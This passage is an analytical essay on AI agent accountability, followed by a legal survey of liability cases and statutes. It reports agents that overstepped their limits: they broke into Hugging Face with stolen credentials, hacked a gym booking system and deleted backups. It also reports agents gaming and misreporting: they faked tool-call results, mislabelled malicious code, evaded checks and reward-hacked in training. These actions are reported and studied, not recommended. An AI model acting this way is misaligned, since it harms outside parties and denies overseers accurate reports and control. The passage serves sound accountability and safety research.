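The scorer was the main reason for about 60 of the agents, and solutions or earlier attempts were the main reason for about 30. The investigators had no time to check these classifications closely, but OpenAI reports supporting evidence that agents often kept working on the intrusion days after they had found the correct flag. This comes close to Ward and colleagues' test of intention. The agents carried on even though they had the flag whatever they did next, so getting the flag was not their reason for continuing, but getting a pass could have been.

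The agents acted on a false belief. OpenAI's version of the scorer checked only the flag, so they could have passed by submitting it. Telling them this would have been a good way to test why they joined the attack. If, for example, 90 of 100 agents joined under the false belief but only ten did after learning the truth, the break-in would have been a means to passing. If 80 still joined, the main cause would have been something else, such as the messages from other agents.

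The messages probably did influence some agents. Some volunteered for experiments that would give the others information but would likely ruin their own chances. These volunteers seem to have had a goal of helping the group, though many of them believed the scorer would disqualify them anyway and so had little to lose. One wrote that its utility was "maybe already near zero". OpenAI concludes that agents adopted goals from one another, much as the models in the share-trading experiments continued another agent's drift.

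So the intrusion served a goal that people had set only if that goal is described loosely. OpenAI wanted the agents to pass by using a particular flaw, and an agent committed to that instruction would have reported that the task was impossible. Passing by any method was closer to what training had rewarded. In one training task, an agent had to recreate software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored and copied it, and the training process rewarded the result. OpenAI found that such behaviour became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the incident. As with the simulated firms where nobody needs a deleted file, the reward depended on the score and not on the harm an intrusion would do to someone outside.

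Gaining access to Hugging Face's systems was a means to an end, so the agents intended it under the formal definitions. The trouble this caused the company was a side effect. The agents may have differed in how much weight they gave that side effect, since at least one avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, though it continued to use stolen credentials.

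### One run, the group or the model

The agent that set up the main message board had an impossible task and wanted help. Another, with the same task and a larger budget, assigned work to many others. A third found the Hugging Face credentials and also vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, which it considered social engineering. A fourth was the first to run its own commands on Hugging Face's servers. It is hard to pick one of these agents as the one that attacked Hugging Face.

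| Candidate | For | Against | OpenAI decisions to examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single run | Each had its own task, budget and log | None carried out the whole attack | Using tasks that no model had solved; letting runs last for days |
| The group | Agents divided up work and often obeyed each other's holds and vetoes; over 90% of those active at the time joined in | They also ignored requests and undid each other's work, and a few refused to take part | Giving separate agents a shared service; not monitoring their reasoning |
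| The model | About 95% of the agents ran on one research model | Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol joined too | Training for persistence and collaboration; rewarding cheats |

The group seems the best unit for predicting what would happen next, since anyone who knew that the board had turned to Hugging Face could predict what most of its members would do, but the model is the better unit for predicting whether it could happen again. Neither unit accounts for everything, because on 19 July agents running on a different unreleased model found material that the earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain control of part of OpenAI's own systems.

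This case is easy because OpenAI trained the models, set up the environment, chose the test and launched the runs. Choosing among these units therefore only changes which of its decisions look most important. In the cloud-bill case, different parties did these things, so the choice of unit could move accountability from one firm to another, but not to the agent.

### What OpenAI knew and left switched off

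OpenAI correctly calls the incident evidence that agents can take dangerous actions "that no human directed", but the same document also describes the decisions that made those actions possible. In late May, an internal team saw an agent use a message board and reach the internet. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were using a message board to move through the network, and the on-call responders advised that nobody needed to stop it. After agents caused an outage on 4 July, OpenAI repaired the affected service, then resumed the tests on 7 July. The leaders handling that response did not know how significant the message board was.

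Different employees therefore knew different parts of the warning, much as at the Bank of New England. Someone could have seen a risk in restarting the tests without foreseeing this particular victim. Whether anyone was reckless depends on what individuals realised, which neither OpenAI's account nor METR's investigation establishes.

OpenAI also tested how often a model compromises outside infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and harness. The company had monitors that read models' reasoning, but had not applied them to these evaluations. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. These are OpenAI's own figures, and it improved the monitors with hindsight. Still, they make it harder to explain the intrusion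 by the agents' goals alone, because changing the setting apparently prevents most such compromises.

Hilbert goes further and concludes that AI output is always a composite of human intentions. People choose the objective, the training data, the setting and the prompt, and someone is responsible for watching what happens afterwards. He proposes tracing these choices and grading each person's responsibility by how specific their intention was and how foreseeable the harm was. This is a good way to find the people an inquiry should question, but calling the output a composite of intentions seems to stretch the word "intention". By the definitions used earlier, OpenAI's staff intended to measure hacking ability, and the intrusion was neither their end nor their means. The case against them rests on what they could have foreseen and prevented, which Hilbert's grading allows for.

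The lawsuits that followed target OpenAI. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, quotes one plaintiff's argument that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents". LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports that the state blames a lack of safeguards.

### Two smaller episodes from training

OpenAI's technical report also describes agents that broke the rules without any help. In one training task, an agent had to make a post on a test website show a particular time, but the site had no control for setting it. The agent took over the machine it was running on and changed the time directly, and the training process rewarded it.

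Intention is much easier to judge here. There was one run, the agent did exactly what the prompt asked for, and it would presumably have used a time setting if the site had offered one. So it took over the machine as a means to a goal that people had given it. But there is almost nothing to hold anyone accountable for, because the only machine it affected was part of OpenAI's training setup.

In May, another agent could not find a file it needed, so it searched Hugging Face's website using a credential that one of the site's users had accidentally made public. The agent probably meant no harm, but the credential belonged to a stranger, who could reasonably complain to OpenAI whatever the agent's goal was. If anyone at OpenAI had noticed the episode at the time, it would also have been a warning about what agents might do when they lacked something they needed for a task.

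### What written reasoning can prove

The investigators had better evidence of intent than most inquiries would have, because they could read the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes before it acts. In Anscombe's terms, such text is closer to a shopper's list, which guides what he buys, than to a detective's list, which records what the shopper bought.

This evidence most strongly shows what the agents had registered. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The restriction had therefore not dropped out of the model's context, as it may have in the cloud-bill case. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

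The reasoning also gives a rough answer to Fischer and Ravizza's question about responding to reasons. Many agents recognised a moral objection, but it rarely changed what they did. One stopped because it had no permission to damage real systems, then resumed when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few agents refused to join, so the model could respond to such reasons in some runs, but an agent that joined the attack might not have stopped even if someone had put the objection to it more forcefully.

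Evidence of concealment, which mattered in *Morissette*, is mixed. Agents often planned to evade automated checks, and some gave malicious files harmless-sounding descriptions. Wijk and colleagues found little reasoning about deceiving people, but no agent alerted a human. The few that considered it wrote that it wasn't their task or that they had no way to do it.

Written reasoning can be incomplete, and a model may write a reason that does not drive its choice. Arghal and colleagues' work with activations shows that this is hard to check even in a small grid. The reasoning in this case is somewhat more credible because the agents showed no interest in falsifying it. They did put great effort into falsifying the record of their actions, because they expected the scorer to read it. One wrote that its thoughts "aren't necessarily logged".

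### Partial logs and interested authors

The agents' efforts to falsify the record partly succeeded. At least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or 7%, contain faked tool-call results. All the fakes Wijk and colleagues found were small, obvious tests, but they note that better fakes would have been harder to detect. They also estimate that the transcripts cover only slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board.

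Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too long for anyone to read them all, so the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. They found that its analyses often favoured the agent in the transcript. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively when it submitted harmful code under an innocent label. The investigators saw no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol lied to them, but doubt that they would have noticed.

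OpenAI also controlled much of the inquiry. It chose the dates, agreed to seven questions and could remove anything that wasn't public. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions and say they noted anything important that OpenAI removed. But they also admit that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some of their judgement calls. In the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the investigation's page on the forum LessWrong, one reader argues that nobody should call it independent on these terms. That seems too harsh on the findings, several of which embarrass OpenAI, but fair as a warning about what the investigators never got to examine. Platformer points out that the law did not require OpenAI to publish this much detail, so without its cooperation there would have been much less to read.

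Even the operator's identity was unclear at first. According to Willison, Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, but did not know which model was behind the attack. The next day, OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, after finding among the agents' files credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced. Hugging Face might never have learned whose agents attacked it if the operator had kept poorer logs or been less willing to come forward.

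The most informative tests of the agents' goals require rerunning the agents under changed conditions. The investigators could not do this for the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated, encrypted and closed to its own researchers. Their agreed scope also excluded how training had produced the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that future inquiries cover both how training produced an agent's behaviour and the "motives" behind it. For accountability, the training history matters more than the motives, because it would show who could have changed those motives but did not, and what those people knew at the time.

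## What courts and statutes rely on

When an AI system causes harm, courts and legislatures ask who built it, who ran it, and what those people knew or should have known. They ask very little about the system's motives. Its autonomy affects some of the rules, usually by moving liability from one person or company to another.

### An airline and its chatbot

Jake Moffatt needed to fly to his grandmother's funeral, and the chatbot on Air Canada's website told him he could claim the bereavement discount after booking. Another page on the site contradicted this, and the airline refused to pay. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told him because the chatbot was a separate entity (Sookman, 2024).

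A tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. It then applied the ordinary test for negligent misrepresentation and found that the airline owed Moffatt, its customer, a duty of care, that the information was wrong, that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it and lost money. Thompson (2024), in *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*, puts the damages at $650.88.

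The tribunal heard very little about how careful the airline had been. Air Canada gave no information about the nature of its chatbot, and Sookman thinks the airline might have defended itself by showing how it had trained and tested the chatbot. He also notes a report that the airline hadn't used AI to build it. The case counts strongly against the argument that a chatbot is responsible for its own actions, but for these reasons it is much weaker evidence of what would happen to a careful company whose AI model made an unexpected mistake.

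In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries, according to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026). The court rejected the defence that users can check the answers for themselves, and regarded the summaries as an expression of Google's business activities.

Older decisions reached similar results for a different reason. In 1972, an American appeals court held an insurer to a policy renewal that its computer had issued, reasoning that a computer operates only as its programmers direct. "If the computer does not think like a man, it is man's fault," the court wrote. That reasoning is hardly true of an agent that chooses for itself which files to delete. The German court's reason applies better to such agents because it doesn't depend on how the software works.

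### Ten bitcoins for one ether

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerns contracts that computer programs made with each other. B2C2 traded cryptocurrencies on an exchange that Quoine ran. Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, had designed software that set prices using the orders already on the exchange. He gave it a fallback price of 10 bitcoins for one ether, another cryptocurrency, in case there were too few orders to work from.

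In April 2017, Quoine changed some passwords and forgot to update its own trading program, which then lost access to outside prices. Few orders were left on the exchange, and B2C2's software used the fallback price. To close the positions of two customers who had borrowed ether, the exchange automatically bought ether from B2C2 at about 250 times the market rate, so the customers paid some 3,092 bitcoins for ether worth about 12.

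Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the customers had made a mistake about the price. Software had made the trades, so the judges had to decide whose knowledge counted, and the majority chose the programmer's. WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal clarifies application of unilateral mistake in algorithmic trading* explains that the test was whether he knew, or should have known, that the other side would accept such an offer only by mistake, and had acted to take advantage of this. The majority considered his knowledge from when he wrote the program until the contract was formed. They found no mistake that could undo the trades, and held that Quoine had broken its contract.

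This approach suited B2C2's software because it was deterministic, meaning it always gave the same output for the same input. One man had also designed nearly all of it, so his knowledge was a good guide to what it would do. A language model agent may respond differently to the same prompt, and thousands of people may have contributed to it. The long period the test covers could still be useful if courts extended the test to whoever runs an agent. An engineer who saw an agent accept absurd prices on Monday and left it running on Tuesday would have relevant knowledge without having programmed anything.

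### Hiring software and a companion chatbot

In *Mobley v. Workday*, Derek Mobley alleged that Workday's software had discriminated against him when it screened his applications for jobs at other companies. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 12 July 2024 a federal court in California let him proceed with a claim that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The court did not decide whether Workday was liable, although Hilbert describes the case as one in which a company was held liable.

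The agent in that claim was the company Workday, not its software. Employers had allegedly delegated part of their hiring to Workday, including the rejection of applicants. A vendor whose software only sorted applicants by each employer's own rule would probably have been in a stronger position. Here the software's discretion increased its vendor's exposure to liability, whereas Air Canada had hoped for the opposite effect.

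*Garcia v. Character Technologies* followed the suicide of a 14-year-old who had formed an attachment to a chatbot. Character Technologies argued that free speech law protected the chatbot's output, which included the message "Please come home to me as soon as possible, my love". In 2025, Judge Conway declined to hold "at this stage" that the output was speech, and she allowed claims that treated the chatbot as a product. Hilbert notes that Google, which hadn't deployed the chatbot, remained a defendant because it had allegedly contributed the underlying technology while knowing the risks. This was an early ruling, so it didn't establish that either company was at fault.

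### Contracts, defences and defective products

Legislatures addressed autonomous software in contract law long before language models existed. Under a Connecticut statute, the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual was aware of the agents' actions or the resulting terms. If the cloud-bill agent had accepted a three-year storage deal, the firm could not get out of the deal merely by showing that the engineer never saw the offer.

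California has ruled out the argument that Air Canada tried. Under the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It defines AI partly by its varying autonomy and its "explicit or implicit objectives", so these features help determine which systems the rule covers but don't excuse the defendant.

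TechNet, an industry group, objected that the bill would exclude arguments about foreseeability and user error and so risk imposing strict liability (liability without fault). The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection replied in *AB 316* (2025) that the bill removed only a theoretical defence that nobody appeared to have used in California. Legislators later clarified the text to allow defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others.

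The seller of the cloud-bill agent therefore couldn't argue in California that the agent had decided by itself to delete the backups. But the seller could argue that nobody could have foreseen the loss, because the agent had completed 10,000 test jobs without deleting a protected file. Courts may find these arguments hard to separate, because both rely on the agent having done something nobody expected. According to an earlier committee analysis, the bill would even have prevented defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably, but the final text seems to allow that argument.

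The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software, takes a different approach. A claimant must prove a defect, harm and a link between them, but not carelessness. Arnold & Porter's *Is change on the horizon for the UK product liability regime?* gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to implement the directive, and the new rules apply to products that reach the market after that date. In judging whether a product is defective, courts must consider its ability to keep learning after release. A maker will therefore find it harder to argue that an agent picked up its dangerous behaviour later.

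The directive wouldn't help the research team, however, because it compensates only individuals and excludes the loss of data used for professional purposes. The team's firm would have to rely on its contract with the seller or prove negligence.

### The British legal statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of legal experts under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, consulted on a draft statement about AI harms early in 2026. It published the final version on 7 July, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The statement covers only harms that nobody caused deliberately, and concludes that existing English law can deal with most of them. It isn't law, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on other technologies.

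The draft defined AI as "a technology that is autonomous" and started from the premise that an AI system cannot be liable because it has no legal personality. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports the taskforce's view that the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for what it does autonomously. But the taskforce thinks developers of general-purpose models will not usually be liable for unforeseeable harms further along the supply chain. In the cloud-bill case, this would leave the agent's seller more exposed to liability than the developer of the model inside it.

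Britain's Automated Vehicles Act makes a similar shift explicit. According to the think tank interface, the Act moves liability from the person in the car to the manufacturer or software developer once the vehicle reaches a certain level of autonomy. This makes sense because a passenger who isn't driving has little chance to prevent a crash.

In contrast to the taskforce's confidence in existing law, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a parliamentary report published in November, lists liability and redress among the gaps in how Britain deals with AI.

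### Risky agents without intentions

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) offers a theory that fits much of this practice. Ayres and Balkin worry that if liability depends on intention, and AI systems have none, people could escape liability by using AI. They propose judging the people who design and use these systems by objective standards, such as reasonable care, regardless of what anyone intended, because replacing a human agent with an AI one should not reduce the care a person owes.

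Where the law requires an intention, Ayres and Balkin would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. The agent would therefore count as intending the loss of the research team's data if that loss was foreseeable, even though the formal definitions of intention discussed earlier treat it as a side effect. The presumption is a legal device for holding the people behind the agent responsible, so it provides no evidence about the agent's aims.

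The law sometimes protects people who cause harm without a guilty state of mind. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A stricter rule might deter people from saying true and useful things. Ayres and Balkin argue that an AI program has no such liberty to protect. If a language model generates false claims that someone committed crimes, they would compare it to a defectively designed product rather than a careless journalist, and ask whether its designers took reasonable steps to prevent this.

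This argument doesn't really depend on AI systems lacking intentions, because an agent could meet every formal definition of intention and still have no political liberty worth protecting. A better objection is that the companies behind these programs can also fear liability. A developer liable for careless errors about politicians might stop its model from discussing them, and readers would lose accurate answers along with false ones. Ayres and Balkin reply that the law doesn't excuse a malicious human speaker just because listeners want to hear him, but that doesn't show what standard should apply to a merely careless developer.

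### Five layers of human choice

Hilbert traces an AI system's output to human choices, which he sorts into five layers. The last column of the table shows how the layers apply to the cloud-bill case.

| Layer | Who chooses | Possible choices in the cloud-bill case |
|---|---|---|
| 0. Objective function | Investors and the model's developer | What training rewards |
| 1. Training and alignment | The model's developer | Using simulated firms where nobody needs a deleted file |
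| 2. Deployment | The agent's seller | Summarising old logs; requiring no approval for deletions |
| 3. User interaction | The engineer | Asking for a 30% cut; granting administrator access |
| 4. Duty of care after deployment | The engineer and the firm | Leaving the agent unsupervised for two weeks |

A court would then ask what each party intended, whether its choices caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and what share of the responsibility it should bear. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The developer chooses how the die is weighted but not which side comes up. Suppose an agent deletes protected files in one job out of 10,000. Nobody can predict which job it will be, but a seller whose customers run a million jobs a year can expect about 100 such losses.

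### Whether the chain of intention breaks

Hilbert claims that the chain of human intention behind an AI system's output is "never broken", only stretched. He allows one exception, a system that could replace its own objective with one not derived from any human input, but he considers such a system science fiction.

Long-horizon agents are a harder test than he suggests, because they can depart from what people intended without changing their objective function. The cloud-bill agent formed its own subgoal of removing old storage. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a smaller case in Australia, where a user wanted a place in a fitness class that was already full. The agent he asked for help allegedly got him one by hacking the gym's bookings and removing another person.

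Hilbert replies that a subgoal which serves a goal someone gave the system makes that person more responsible. He quotes Anscombe's remark that it is nonsense to deny intending the means one takes to one's end. But the user in Australia wanted a place in the class, and the agent chose the means of getting it. Nobody intended the hack under Hilbert's own distinction between a goal, which a system's objective function encodes, and an intention, which is a human act of choosing and endorsing that goal.

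Some subgoals don't serve the goal that people gave. In the share-trading experiments, agents kept unsuitable shares because they had inherited another agent's log. One can still trace this behaviour through a chain of causes to the people who trained and deployed the models. But if any earlier human choice keeps that chain intact, it can hardly break, and an intact chain doesn't establish who was at fault. The California committee that analysed AB 316 was less confident than Hilbert. It expected that an AI tool would eventually do something that its owner didn't want and that nobody could trace to a human design choice.

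This objection does not defeat Hilbert's theory, just as it did not in the Hugging Face case, because Hilbert also holds people responsible for kinds of harm they could have foreseen. This makes his position similar to Ayres and Balkin's. Blycha and colleagues add that deployers now ought to know about such harm because there are published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions.

Whether the harm was foreseeable then depends heavily on how broadly a court describes it. In the Australian case, it was foreseeable that the agent would exceed its instructions, but perhaps not that it would hack a gym's booking system. A very narrow description excuses nearly everyone, while a very broad one makes nearly every accident foreseeable and turns a test of fault into something close to strict liability.

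### Proof, shared fault and model developers

Even if a kind of harm was foreseeable, a victim usually has to prove that someone's carelessness caused it. Hilbert concedes that this is hard when the evidence is inside a model the defendant controls. The research team would have trouble showing that the harness's summary, rather than the model's training, led to the deletion. He suggests that when a system causes harm of a foreseeable kind, courts should presume the system was defective unless the company shows it took adequate care.

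Long chains of agents make proof harder still. Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes a task that one agent divides among thousands of others, so no human can easily reconstruct what happened. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) explains how Farrar and two colleagues use medieval English law on dogs, foxes and wolves to classify AI systems by their risk and by whether someone can answer for them. Their "wolves" are dangerous systems beyond anyone's control, for which existing law might hold nobody accountable. The article presents the Hugging Face intrusion as a version of the wolf problem. But OpenAI owned and ran the agents involved, so the case seems closer to their category of dangerous animals with owners.

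Hilbert also concedes that it is hard to divide fault among several companies. Suppose agents from three developers together cause a $300,000 loss, and a court assigns the developers 50%, 30% and 20% of the fault. If the first developer is bankrupt and each owes only its own share, the victim recovers $150,000. If each is liable for the whole loss, the victim can recover all of it from the other two, who pay more than their shares. California's ban on blaming the AI doesn't specify which rule applies. Srinivasan (2026) asks legislators to choose between them and mentions a third option, presuming that the developer of the agent directing the others is mainly responsible.

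Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, argues that essential gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers, and the theories and cases above suggest why. Agency law mainly connects an agent to whoever deploys it, and Hilbert finds it unclear how far that law reaches the company that trained the underlying model. That company can also say that it didn't choose the agent's tools, permissions or task. A court may keep an upstream company in a lawsuit, as in *Garcia*, but the plaintiff there alleged that Google had known about the risks.

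Making liability depend on what developers knew has a drawback. Ramakrishnan warns that the threat of lawsuits can discourage frontier developers from investigating and disclosing new risks, though society relies heavily on them to do so. Courts can also ask what a developer should have known, but it is hard to show what an investigation would have found if nobody carried it out. Ramakrishnan therefore wants regulators or independent experts to check developers' work before any harm occurs.

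California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, may clarify how much care a model developer owes. The state blames a lack of safeguards and alleges that the company misled the public about safety.

A separate dispute is whether developers should be strictly liable, meaning that they pay for harm even when they have been careful. Suppose monitoring costs a developer $2 million a year and reduces the expected harm to others from $10 million to $3 million. The developer has reason to pay for monitoring whether it is strictly liable or liable only for carelessness. If it is liable only for carelessness, the victims bear the remaining $3 million. Under strict liability the developer bears that loss, so it has a reason to look for precautions that no court would have known to demand. Blycha and colleagues warn that strict liability could also deter companies that have no practical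 way to manage or insure the risk from using agents.
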